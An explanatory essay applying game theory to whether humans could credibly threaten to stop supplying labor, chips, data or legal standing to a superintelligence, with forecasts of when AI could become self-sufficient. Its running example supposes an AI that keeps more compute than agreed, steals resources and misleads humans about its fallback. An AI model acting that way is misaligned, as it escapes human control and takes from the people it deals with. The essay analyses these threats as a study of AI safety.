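# Would a Human Threat to Stop Cooperating with a Superintelligence Be Believable?

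## What would humans threaten to withdraw, and when is such a threat believable?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. One hope for living well alongside such a system is that humans and the AI will need each other. As long as the AI depends on things that humans supply, humans keep some bargaining power over it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars, and argues that it fails as AI capability grows. Much depends on the human threat to stop cooperating, and game theory explains a good deal about when threats work.

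Suppose that humans and a superintelligence have a standing bargain. Humans run the power plants and chip factories and let the AI use a fixed share of the world's computing power for its own projects. In return, the AI designs medicines. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a small version of this trade, computing power for a cancer cure, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). After some years the AI starts to keep more computing power than the terms allow and to send fewer medicines. Going to court may not help. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to make contracts, but they concede that ordinary legal process could not enforce a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. So humans threaten to stop cooperating unless the AI returns to the old terms.

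Humans could threaten to withdraw their labor, so that technicians, miners and builders no longer work for the AI. They could withdraw compute by switching off the chips and data centers they control and supplying no new ones. They could withdraw data by closing off the records, measurements and human feedback from which the AI learns about the world. They could also withdraw legitimacy, in which case courts would stop enforcing the AI's contracts and officials would stop treating its decisions as valid. Here, "exit" means that humans stop supplying what the AI gets from them and give up what they get from it. Exit is one source of leverage, which is the loss that one party can impose on the other. Mohseni counts a second source, the direct damage that humans could do in a conflict, but a threat to exit does not use it.

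None of this would matter if the AI wanted exactly what humans want, because it would then have no reason to take more than its share. From here on, we assume that its goals can differ from human ones. This assumption is modest because, as Mohseni points out, it requires no view about the inner life of AI systems. It requires only that they act as if they pursue goals and that those goals can depart from what their developers intended, and researchers have observed both. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the stronger assumption that the AI gives human welfare no weight.

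### Threats that nobody would carry out

*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) defines a threat as a pledge to make an opponent worse off if they act against one's wishes. A threat that works requires nothing more of the threatener. If it fails, the threatener must either carry it out, at some loss to themselves, or back down. An opponent who can foresee the threatener backing down will ignore the threat from the start.

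In the textbook case, from Rasmusen (2005), *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a monopolist earns 300 while it has a market to itself. A second firm can enter at a cost of 10. If it does, the monopolist can share the market, and the two firms split revenue of 100, or it can start a price war that drives revenue to zero. Sharing leaves the newcomer with 40 and the monopolist with 50. A price war leaves them with −10 and 0. The monopolist would like the newcomer to expect a price war, because the newcomer would then stay out. But once the newcomer has entered, the 300 is gone whatever the monopolist does, so the monopolist shares the market and earns 50 rather than 0. The newcomer foresees this and enters.

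Solving a game this way, from the last decision to the first, is called backward induction. It gives a different answer from the older test for a stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither party gains by changing its own plan alone. "Stay out" paired with "fight any entrant" passes the older test, since the monopolist loses nothing by planning to fight while nobody enters. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Reinhard Selten built on Schelling's work on commitments to propose a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that starts when a player has to decide, knowing what has happened so far, and it is treated as a game of its own. A set of plans is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones that play never reaches. The monopolist's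 plan fails in the subgame that begins after entry. When Selten shared the Nobel prize in 1994, Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* described the achievement as a way to exclude empty threats, which a player would have no interest in carrying out when the occasion arose.

A threat is credible, then, if the threatener would choose to carry it out when the time came. Sincerity beforehand doesn't matter, because the monopolist may fully intend to fight and later find that sharing is more profitable.

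### The bargain in numbers

The dispute over computing power has the same structure. The AI moves first and either keeps the bargain or breaches it. If it breaches, humans either tolerate the breach or leave. The payoffs below are invented and show what each party gets per period, say a year.

| Outcome | Humans | AI | Cost of exit to humans, from here | Cost of exit to the AI, from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
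| Bargain kept | 100 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Breach | 80 | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Exit | 30 | 90 | – | – |

The two parties' figures can be in different units, because each party compares only its own figures with one another. The AI's 100 might be a quantity of computation and the humans' 100 a standard of living.

The bottom row shows the exit payoffs, which are what each party has left after cooperation ends. This is known in bargaining theory as the disagreement point. Mohseni distinguishes it from what humans had before there was any AI. If cooperation ends, humans may lose land, energy and materials to an AI that now competes with them, and end up poorer than if the AI had never existed.

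If the AI breaches the bargain, humans get 80 by staying and 30 by exiting, so they stay. The AI can foresee this, so it expects 120 from breaching and 100 from keeping the bargain, and it breaches. The threat to exit fails to deter this breach, even though exit would leave the AI worse off than keeping the bargain would.

When humans decide whether to carry out the threat, the bargain has already been broken, so they can no longer get the 100 it would have given them, just as the monopolist could no longer get 300 after entry. They can live with the breach and get 80, or exit and get 30. They would therefore lose 50 points by carrying out the threat, although exit leaves them 70 below the kept bargain. By either measure they lose more points than the AI does, but the threat is unbelievable because exit is worse for them than living with the breach.

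By the same reasoning, humans would put up with any breach that left them more than 30. Their threat to leave is believable if the AI would push them down to 25, but not if it would push them down to 35. By itself, the option to leave therefore protects only the first 30 points of human benefit. How the parties would divide the 70 points above that is a matter for theories of bargaining.

Thompson reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. An AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Humans punish theft only if punishing would hurt them less than the theft does, and an AI that expects no punishment steals. In a second version, the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move part of their production to a rival AI nearby. That threat is believable because the rival takes less than the local AI, so humans do better by leaving than by staying and losing everything.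 The threat still doesn't restore honest trade. If the local AI cares enough about the future, it steals a moderate amount, little enough that humans stay.

### Would humans do it, and would the AI care?

Two questions run together in ordinary talk about threats. One is whether humans would carry the threat out. The other is whether the AI would lose enough to care. The political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, calls a threat credible if it is rational to execute and capable if it hurts, meaning that it leaves the target worse off than if the target had never taken the forbidden action. (Slantchev draws a related line, for threats that create only a risk of war, between a risk that the threatener can accept and one that is large enough to work.)

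A threat can pass one test and fail the other. In the running example, exit is capable, since the AI gets 90 instead of 100, but it is not credible. Exit would be credible but not capable if humans could get 85 on their own and the AI could get 105. Humans would then leave rather than accept 80, but the AI would breach anyway and let them go. Zagare shows that deterrence always fails when the threat is not capable, so such a threat would not deter the AI however determined humans are.

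How large a loss must be to deter the AI depends partly on how sure the AI is that humans would leave. A breach gains it 20 if humans give in and loses it 10 if they leave, so it breaks even when it puts the chance of exit at two in three. Humans would therefore not need to convince it completely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the corresponding point about two countries in a territorial dispute, where a commitment to retaliate with high enough probability deters as well as a certain one. If the AI's exit payoff were 40 instead of 90, it would lose on average by breaching whenever the chance of exit was above one in four. A larger loss can thus make up for a good deal of doubt about human resolve, though not for certainty that humans will give in. These payoffs are invented, and working out what each side would really lose requires evidence about supply chains and human dependence.

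Whether the threat works also depends on who moves last. In one of Zagare's games, a defender resists a challenge even though all-out conflict would be its worst outcome. It is right to resist, because the challenger gets one more move and would rather back down than fight. In the running example, humans begin to leave, and the AI then chooses between accepting their exit, worth 90 to it, and restoring the bargain, worth 100. It restores the bargain. Humans who expected this would begin to leave without much fear, and the threat would work. But humans also have a reason to back down, since they get 80 if they return on the AI's terms. If they have the last chance to give way, the AI can wait for them to return. I would not rely heavily on either ordering, since nothing in the example so far determines who moves last.

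### When the bargain comes up again every year

In a standing bargain, a party that expects to deal with the other again has to weigh today's gain against what it may lose later. Its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and 100 the year after counts as 81. In *Reputation and Repeated Games*, Rasmusen (2006) works through a case in which two players get 5 each per period while both cooperate. A player who cheats gets 10 once and then nothing, because the other never cooperates again. Cooperation is worth continuing if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The prospect of losing future cooperation can therefore keep each side to the bargain, provided that no last round is known in advance. In a known last round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat.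 Expecting this, they also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. Schelling saw in the 1950s that parties can create repeated dealings by dividing one large bargain into consecutive pieces, and the many small trades that Salib and Goldstein recommend have the same effect. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system that can restore itself from backups has no natural lifespan.

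However patient the AI is, subgame perfection also requires that humans prefer punishing a breach to tolerating it, given what they would lose. In the running example, leaving for good would give humans 30 a year, against 80 for putting up with the breach, so they would not do it at any discount factor. Leaving for one year could be worthwhile if it brought the AI back to the original terms and if giving in would mean living with the breach forever. Humans would then give up 50 once and gain 20 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, those later gains are worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today, which covers the loss of 50 once δ reaches 5/7, or about 0.71. Many governments and firms are that patient from one year to the next. But the AI might not return to 100/100. While humans were getting by on 30, it could offer them 80 again, and they would be better off that year if they accepted.

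## Is the threat empty because leaving would hurt humans more?

If humans left, they would lose 70 points and the AI would lose 10, compared with keeping the bargain. Slantchev disputes the common view that a threat like this cannot be credible because it would hurt the threatener more than the target. He calls this view the hurt-more criterion and argues that it rests on a misunderstanding of how people decide whether to give in to a threat.

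His counterexample is a stylized version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States blockades Cuba. The Soviet Union can turn its ships back and lose 2, or run the blockade. If it runs the blockade, the United States must fight or back down. In a war, the United States would lose 10 and the Soviet Union 5. But the United States would lose 15 by backing down, so it would fight. Soviet leaders who foresee this turn back, because they would rather lose 2 than 5. The threat works although war would hurt the Americans twice as much as the Soviets, because each government compares only its own alternatives. If the United States would lose 16 in a war, it would back down, and the threat would fail however much the Soviet Union stood to lose.

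The same holds for humans and the AI. Suppose that exit left the AI with nothing instead of 90. If humans left after the breach, the AI would lose 120 and humans would lose 50. Humans would still prefer the 80 they get by staying to the 30 they get by leaving, so the AI would still breach. Now suppose that exit leaves the AI with 90 again, but the breach leaves humans with 25 rather than 80. Humans would then leave, so the AI would do better to keep the bargain and get 100 than to breach and end up with 90. This threat works, although exit still leaves humans 70 below the kept bargain and the AI only 10 below it.

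"Hurts more" also has no clear meaning when the two parties' points measure different things. If we write the AI's payoffs in units a tenth as large, its loss from exit goes from 10 to 100, which is more than the human loss of 70, but neither party has a reason to decide differently.

### When humans would punish a theft

Thompson's simplest model, in which an AI can buy zinc from humans or steal it, gives an exact condition for a credible threat. If the AI trades, it earns E. If it steals and humans do nothing, it earns S, which is more than E, and humans suffer a harm H. If humans respond with a sanction, they take the zinc back but lose C in total, and the AI suffers a penalty P that leaves it worse off than if it had traded. The sanctions Thompson has in mind are fines, caps on electricity or computing power, loss of internet access, or forfeiting a bond the AI posted for good behavior.

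Humans impose the sanction, and so deter the theft, only if C is smaller than H. The penalty P affects only the AI's choice between trading and stealing, so a harsher penalty doesn't help humans who would lose too much by imposing the sanction.

In the running example, exit cannot deter a breach that leaves humans 20 worse off, because exit would hurt them more than the breach. A sanction that left humans 15 worse off in all, and left the AI with less than 100, would deter it. Thompson adds that humans may be right to let some theft pass, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants chips or political power, or one that merely pollutes.

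This model assumes that humans are strong enough to punish the AI. Thompson drops that assumption in later models, where the AI can undo or evade any sanction, and humans who attempt one only add to their losses. Exit requires less strength than punishment because humans need only stop supplying things, provided that the AI cannot seize what they withhold.

### What the option to leave protects

So far the AI has had only one breach available, which moves 20 points from humans to itself. Suppose that it can move any number of points in the same way, so that the two shares always add up to 200. Since humans stay as long as they get more than 30, the AI takes everything down to that level and keeps 170. (At exactly 30 humans have no reason to prefer either course, and the AI can add a sliver to make sure that they stay.)

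This floor under the human share depends only on what humans could get on their own. If that were 60, the floor would rise to 60. If the AI's exit payoff fell from 90 to 40, exit would hurt the AI far more, but the floor would stay at 30. A larger loss to the AI helps humans only when the AI is unsure whether they would leave.

An AI that is unsure where the floor is has a reason to give humans a margin. Suppose it thinks humans are equally likely to get 30 or 40 on their own. If it gives them 40, it gets 160 for certain. If it gives them 30, it gets 170 if they stay and 90 if they go, an average of 130, so it would give them 40. Humans who conceal how badly they would manage alone might therefore do somewhat better than the floor, though concealing this from a superintelligence could be hard.

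### Splitting what cooperation produces

Both parties prefer cooperation to exit as long as humans get between 30 and 110 of the 200 points. Bargaining theory tries to predict where in that range they will settle, which can depend heavily on how much exit would hurt each side relative to the other.

The classic answer comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists four conditions he imposed on any reasonable solution. The solution must not depend on the units in which we measure each party's payoffs, and it must leave no gain unused that would benefit both. It must stay the same if we remove options the parties would not have chosen anyway, and it must give equal payoffs to two parties in interchangeable positions. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the division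 that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without a deal.

If no deal means exit, a human share of h gives humans a gain of h − 30 and the AI a gain of (200 − h) − 90 = 110 − h. The product (h − 30)(110 − h) is largest at h = 70. Giving each party its exit payoff and splitting the remaining 80 points evenly leads to the same division, with humans getting (200 + 30 − 90)/2 = 70 and the AI getting 130.

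If humans and the AI got 100 each, humans would lose 70 from a breakdown and the AI only 10, so the AI could hold out for more. If humans got 70 and the AI got 130, each would lose 40. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) gives a simple model of this kind of bargaining, in which each party chooses how tough to be and more toughness always raises the risk of a breakdown. The model leads to an even split of the gains. A party that minds risk more gets a smaller share.

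We can compare these harms without a common scale of welfare by using the rate at which one party's points can be traded for the other's, which is one for one in the example. If we rewrite the AI's payoffs in smaller units, that rate changes to match, and Nash's solution still gives the same division of computing power and medicines.

### Threats that bind

In the 1950 version, the parties have no say over what happens without a deal. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets them influence it. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the game in two stages. Each party first picks a threat, and the two threats together determine what each would get if talks failed. The parties then divide the gains over that outcome by the 1950 rule.

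Nash assumed that these threats are binding. The economist John Harsanyi explained at Kuhn and colleagues' seminar that parties in Nash's cooperative games can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. If talks fail, they must carry out the threat even if they no longer want to.

Under this assumption, something close to the hurt-more criterion is true. The humans' share is 200 plus their fallback minus the AI's, all divided by two. A threat therefore helps them if it lowers the AI's fallback by more than their own, and a threat to leave does not. If the breach continued whenever there was no deal, the fallbacks would be 80 for humans and 120 for the AI, and humans would get 80. Binding themselves to leave would lower their own fallback by 50 and the AI's by only 30, so they would get 70. The AI may have better threats. If it could bind itself to do damage that took humans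 from 30 to 0 and lowered its own fallback by 10, humans would get 60.

The hurt-more criterion is therefore a reasonable guide to which threats are worth making if, as Nash assumes, nobody can back out of them. Because of that assumption, it doesn't show whether a threat is credible. Humans could do better with a binding threat to leave after any breach. The AI would then keep the bargain, which gives it 100, rather than fall to 90. But that threat would bind humans to particular terms, whereas Nash's parties bind themselves only to a punishment and leave the terms open.

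### Leaving as a choice

Under Nash's formula, the AI's exit payoff of 90 counts in its favor whether or not it would ever leave. Several economists objected to using the formula this way. Leaving is a choice, so a threat to leave has to pass the same test as any other threat.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the models behind this objection. Two parties take turns proposing a division, and a party that refuses an offer can make the next one. Both would rather have their share sooner, so delay hurts both. Rubinstein proved in 1982 that, under fairly general conditions, this game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the parties agree at once. If both have the discount factor δ, the party that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total. At δ = 0.9 that is about 105 of the 200 points, and the amount approaches 100 as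 the time between offers shrinks.

If a party that has just refused an offer can leave and take its exit payoff, the bargain stays the same unless leaving would give that party more than the bargain does. If it would, the other party raises its offer just enough to match. Economists call this the outside option principle. In the running example, exit is worth 30 to humans and 90 to the AI. Both are less than the 100 each side gets from an even split, so the parties still split the total evenly.

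An AI that is getting 100 would not leave to get 90, so its threat to leave is as empty as the humans' threat. If the AI could get 110 by leaving, an agreement would give it 110 and humans 90. Nash's formula, with exit as the fallback, would then give humans only 60.

The difference depends on two things that are easy to confuse: what the parties live on while they are still arguing, and what they get after somebody has left for good. Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish them in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*. In their solution, payoffs in the absence of any arrangement are a starting point, which the rule subtracts before it divides the gains. What a party could get by going off alone can instead act as a limit, which matters only if the bargain would give that party less. They find that what a group within a larger bargain could get by itself always acts as a limit. That would apply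 to a few countries that threatened, on their own, to stop supplying the AI.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the principle in the laboratory. Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, which the experimenters called "split the difference". Their rival prediction, "deal me out", came from the game of alternating offers. Under "deal me out", an outside option changes the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise go elsewhere. The two predictions differ when an outside option is worth something but less than the bargain, as both exit payoffs are in the running example. "Deal me out" performed well against "split the difference". This result favors 100 over 70 in the running example, at least if the AI and humans bargain as the subjects did. But the subjects were people bargaining with other people, and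 an experimenter made sure that agreements held.

The result also depends on when a party can leave. In the game above, a party can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to keep them. Shaked, as reported in the survey by Binmore and colleagues, found that a party who can leave right after its own offer is refused can present that offer as final, and that the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared the two arrangements in an experiment. In theory, the party that makes the first offer should get much more when it can leave after a refusal. The results fit this prediction once Sloof allowed for a sizable group of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes.

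### If only the AI makes offers

In a third kind of model, one party makes all the offers. Binmore and colleagues leave such models out of their survey because these models give that party all the bargaining power, which conflicts with the usual idea of bargaining. If the AI made all the offers, it would offer humans 30 or slightly more, and they would accept. The outcome is the same when the AI can choose the size of its breach.

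| Theory | Humans | AI | Humans, if their exit payoff rose by 10 | Humans, if the AI's exit payoff fell by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option principle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nash's solution, with exit as the fallback | 70 | 130 | 75 | 75 |
| The AI makes all the offers | 30 | 170 | 40 | 30 |

Making exit worse for the AI helps humans only under Nash's solution. When the AI makes all the offers, humans gain only from improving their own lives outside the bargain.

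### Which assumptions fit a superintelligence?

An even split requires that delay hurt both parties equally, and there is little reason to expect that. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, a party's share grows with its patience. When offers follow each other quickly, humans' share of the total is the AI's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If humans discount the future at 4 percent a year and the AI at 1 percent, humans get a fifth of the total, or 40. If humans were about six times as impatient as the AI, only the option to leave would keep their share from falling below 30. In a related model, each side loses a fixed amount for every day without agreement. The side that loses less per day then takes all or nearly all of the gains, even if the difference is small. If that side were the AI, humans would get little more than what leaving guarantees them.

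The even split also supposes that the two parties are equally badly off while they argue. An AI that has already taken the extra computing power is better off than the humans. If humans keep working during the talks, the AI collects 120 and has no reason to concede anything, so humans stay at 80. If humans stop work until the talks end, they live on 30 and the AI on 90, and the prediction for humans becomes Nash's 70. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) supports using what the parties live on during the talks as the fallback. It models parties who settle because delay leaves them worse off, and others who settle because talks might collapse for good. Both models lead to Nash's solution if the fallback matches the reason for settling. If the parties fear collapse, the fallback is what each would have after it, which again gives humans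 70.

Nash's own assumptions are also demanding. He assumed that the two parties are equally skilled at bargaining and that each fully knows the other's preferences. A superintelligence would probably understand what humans want far better than humans understand what it wants. Humans might not even know the AI's exit payoff. If the AI persuaded them that it could get 110 on its own rather than 90, Nash's solution would give them 60 instead of 70. This particular deception would also benefit the AI under the outside option principle, where humans would lose 10.

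The model in which the AI makes all the offers looks extreme for two firms haggling over a price, but less so for an AI that can keep more of the computing power for itself. Such an AI can change the terms by acting, without proposing them first, and humans can only stay or leave. Humans could more easily make their own offers if they controlled something the AI had to ask for each time, such as new chips.

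All three predictions also assume that the parties carry out whatever they agree, but the dispute began because the AI did not. Without that assumption, theory predicts much less about the split. Abreu and Pearce study parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign enforceable contracts. Each party has a small probability of being a stubborn type who never changes course, and ordinary bargainers find it worthwhile to imitate such types. As that probability shrinks, each party can secure nearly its share from Nash's 1953 game by demanding that share and acting out its threat until the other concedes. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem here than in Nash's original setting. But without enforceable contracts, as the 2007 paper explains, many different divisions can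 persist, depending on what each party expects of the other.

As Salib and Goldstein concede, courts could not enforce the most important promises between humans and a superintelligence, so an agreement on 70 or 100 could be broken in the same way as the original bargain. If nothing else restrains the AI, humans can count on no more than 30, and only while leaving would still bring them that much.

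## What would an AI lose if humans stopped cooperating?

The AI's exit payoff of 90 is an invented figure, and whether exit hurts the AI depends on it. Cooperation in the running example produces 200 points, and an AI that could keep humans' help while giving them nothing would get all of them. On its own it gets 90, so its independence, the share of its full output that it could produce without any human contribution, is 45 percent. Exit hurts the AI only if its independence is below 50 percent, because the kept bargain gives it 100 points. Above that level, it would do better alone than under the old terms, and humans could not hold it to those terms by threatening to leave.

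Present AI systems are nowhere near self-sufficient. In a post from the start of 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If people stopped supplying everything at once, today's systems would run for a while on what people had already built, and then stop. How quickly the loss of human cooperation would hurt them depends on what people stop supplying.

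### Labor

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Timothy B. Lee of the newsletter *Understanding AI* debate how soon this could change. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems going, and Lee does not dispute the figure. These people run power plants, mine quartz, repair the machines in chip factories and replace fiber-optic cables on telephone poles. Machines can often do nearly all of such a job but still need a person for the last one percent. Lee points out that those people can't all live in one place. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do what the machines can't.

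A general strike against the AI would probably disrupt its electricity supply first, because a power grid needs constant attention, while factories can draw on stocks of metal for some time.

The number of people involved matters as much as the kind of work. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to keep a good part of humanity willing. Cotra worries about the point at which it needs only thousands, because a small group that it coerced or that sided with it would then be enough. Such an AI might still have an independence of zero, since it would fail in a world without people, but nearly all of humanity could stop cooperating without much effect on it. Lee doubts that the number can fall that low before robots can do everything. He thinks an AI would need tens of millions of people even if it made all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces merely carried them out.

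### Compute

Switching off the data centers would take effect at once, but humans can do this only where they still control the switch, and the dispute in the running example began when the AI refused to give back computing power. Withholding new chips would work more slowly, but it requires no access to the AI's buildings.

In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that this slower refusal would keep a superintelligence dependent on human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years. Advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses these machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build, and even then many of its chips may be unusable. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Korean rival Samsung buy the same equipment, but by dnhkng's figures more than 90 percent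 of TSMC's 3-nanometer chips were usable in 2025, against about half of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the difference to knowledge that engineers have picked up over decades and never written down.

Chips also wear out. AI Impacts, in an older essay arguing that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, gives AI processors a life of about five to seven years. To see how much the AI's exit payoff depends on new supplies, suppose that it gets 90 in the first year after exit, the power stays on, and a fifth of its remaining chips fail every year. Its payoff falls to 72 in the second year and about 58 in the third. At a discount factor of 0.9, this shrinking payoff is worth the same as a steady 32 a year, and at 0.99 it is worth the same as about 4 a year.

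A patient AI loses more from human exit because it cares more about the years in which it has no working chips, although patience usually strengthens a bargainer. With an exit payoff of 32, the AI would lose on average by breaching the bargain if it put the chance of human exit above about 23 percent. With a payoff of 90, that threshold was two in three. The steady 90 in the running example therefore describes an AI that can already largely replace its own hardware.

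An AI that could learn to make chips before its old ones failed would lose less. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on the engineers' knowledge while they are still around, since automating their work would be profitable. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI might do the job badly at first and then work it out by trial and error. The comparison between TSMC and Samsung shows how slowly a company of human engineers catches up, which is only weak evidence about a superintelligence. But trial and error in a chip factory uses up wafers and takes time, however fast the AI thinks.

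### Data

People proposed withholding data as a protest before today's AI systems existed. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated what would happen if users of a recommender system, which suggests films or products, deleted their data and carried on as anonymous guests. They retrained the system without the strikers' data and measured how well it still recommended. Strikes of moderate size reduced its accuracy to that of the best systems in 1999. Such strikes would still need many people. A plan for a strike against Netflix called for 30 percent of its users, or about 55 million people, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

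Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Data Leverage*, explain why the number of people who join a data strike matters so much. Each additional piece of data improves a system less than the one before, so a company with a lot of data loses little when a small group leaves. The strikers lose the most, because the system can no longer tailor its suggestions to them. The threat to exit has the same drawback on a larger scale.

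Developers have since found ways to rely less on new human data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model uses a small set of examples to write instructions, dialogues, reasoning and whole bodies of training text, which developers filter and use to train other models. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, a model can also learn from its own attempts. These methods reduce the leverage of people who supply text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even publishers may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licenses.

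People also can't take back what a model has already learned. Vincent, Li and colleagues warn that deleting data achieves little if a company is allowed to keep a model it trained on that data. An AI that held a copy of itself would be under no obligation to delete it.

Withholding data would hurt an AI most where the knowledge has never been recorded on a computer, such as the habits of an experienced chip engineer. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, notes that records of office work are plentiful, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. An AI would need that data to replace human workers, so withholding it would mainly protect the leverage humans have through their labor, and only until the AI learned the work.

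### Legitimacy

AI systems currently have no legal standing to lose. Salib and Goldstein write that under current law, AI systems belong to the companies that make them. The owners may copy, alter or delete them, and the authorities would side with an owner against an AI that resisted. An AI that wanted to buy chips for its own purposes would have to act through a company or a person. In the running example, the AI has gained more legal standing than this, and humans could withdraw that standing.

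Salib and Goldstein think law matters because it coordinates people. Judges, police officers and company managers act on shared expectations about what everyone else will do. A judge who privately saw good reasons to enforce an AI's contract probably wouldn't do so if written law forbade it. If humans withdrew the AI's legal standing, its suppliers might demand payment in advance or stop dealing with it for fear of prosecution. But some people would probably keep trading with it as long as it paid them. Salib and Goldstein observe that even an AI without rights could gather resources by persuading people and making promises.

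All of this assumes that the AI needs something from people. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights to contract and own property do little good once humans have nothing of value to offer. An AI with its own mines, factories and robots doesn't need courts to enforce contracts with suppliers. It might still prefer a compliant public to one that sabotages its power lines, but then people's leverage comes from the damage they could do, not from withdrawing their cooperation. Legitimacy mainly changes how easily an AI can get labor and chips from people, and a superintelligence that could supply both itself could probably do without legitimacy.

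### When could an AI sustain itself?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of one within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Cotra thinks these machines are not very useful mainly because no AI can yet control them well enough, a problem that better AI would solve. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades with modest upkeep. He also expects robots to spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee, a journalist, visited a company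 with simple, working sidewalk delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Once somebody builds a robot with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are a hundred million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, expects faster growth. AI systems would first direct human workers, watching through cameras and advising them in real time, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. In the last stage, very small machines would build things far faster than factories can. Forethought estimates that self-reproducing robots would at first double in number about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling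 of the world's robots took six years.

If there were 10,000 robots as capable as people and an AI needed 10 million, their number would have to double about ten times. At one doubling a year, that would take ten years. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as they become cheaper to make. If the rate doubled after every third, reaching 10 million would take a little over five years. Lee's objection applies to the starting point, since robots that break down every week would spend much of their time repairing one another. Cotra also thinks superintelligent systems could avoid relying on robots by designing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI might find such a technology but thinks it could take decades.

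In another post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates several stages that a single date conceals. She asks how far an industry's output would fall if all the humans vanished. In every major industry, it has always been 100 percent. She calls the first point at which machines could keep some output going without humans, however poorly, "adequacy". At "parity", losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the humans, and at "supremacy" output would rise without humans. Independence in an industry is the share of output that would survive, so it rises above zero at adequacy and reaches one by supremacy. Cotra wrote in 2026 that AI systems were very close to adequacy in AI research and might conceivably have reached it already. She expects chip and power production to follow later. Production matters more for the threat to exit, because even an AI that does brilliant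 research can't run without power.

These forecasts and the silicon leash concern different situations. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work, so her ten-year forecast assumes a lot of human help. dnhkng asks how long a superintelligence would depend on people who could refuse to help. Both could be right, because an AI might become self-sufficient by 2036 if people built the robots and trained it to use them, but be unable to sustain itself if they stopped in 2030. If so, people would partly control how long their leverage lasts.

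The AI might also be unsure whether it could survive without humans. AI Impacts argues that it would have to test whether it could run a grid and make chips before it could count on doing so, and that humans would notice such tests more easily than deception about its goals. An AI that skipped the tests would risk relying on skills it had never used. Humans therefore have some leverage even over an AI that could survive without them, as long as it does not know that it could.

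### How much independence ends the bargain?

Mohseni models how this leverage runs out. Humans get a share x of the world's resources and the AI gets the rest. The AI turns each unit of resources into κ units of whatever it wants, where κ (kappa) is its capability. It works at full productivity only if humans receive enough to sustain their labor, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ (theta) of the full amount, where θ is the AI's independence from humans.

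Suppose first that the AI does not care about humans at all. With all the resources and no human help, it produces κθ. With human help it produces κ(1 − x). It prefers to cooperate only if 1 − x is larger than θ, so it will never give humans a share larger than 1 − θ. Let x_h be the share humans need to live as well as they did before there was any AI. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible only if

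θ < 1 − x_h.

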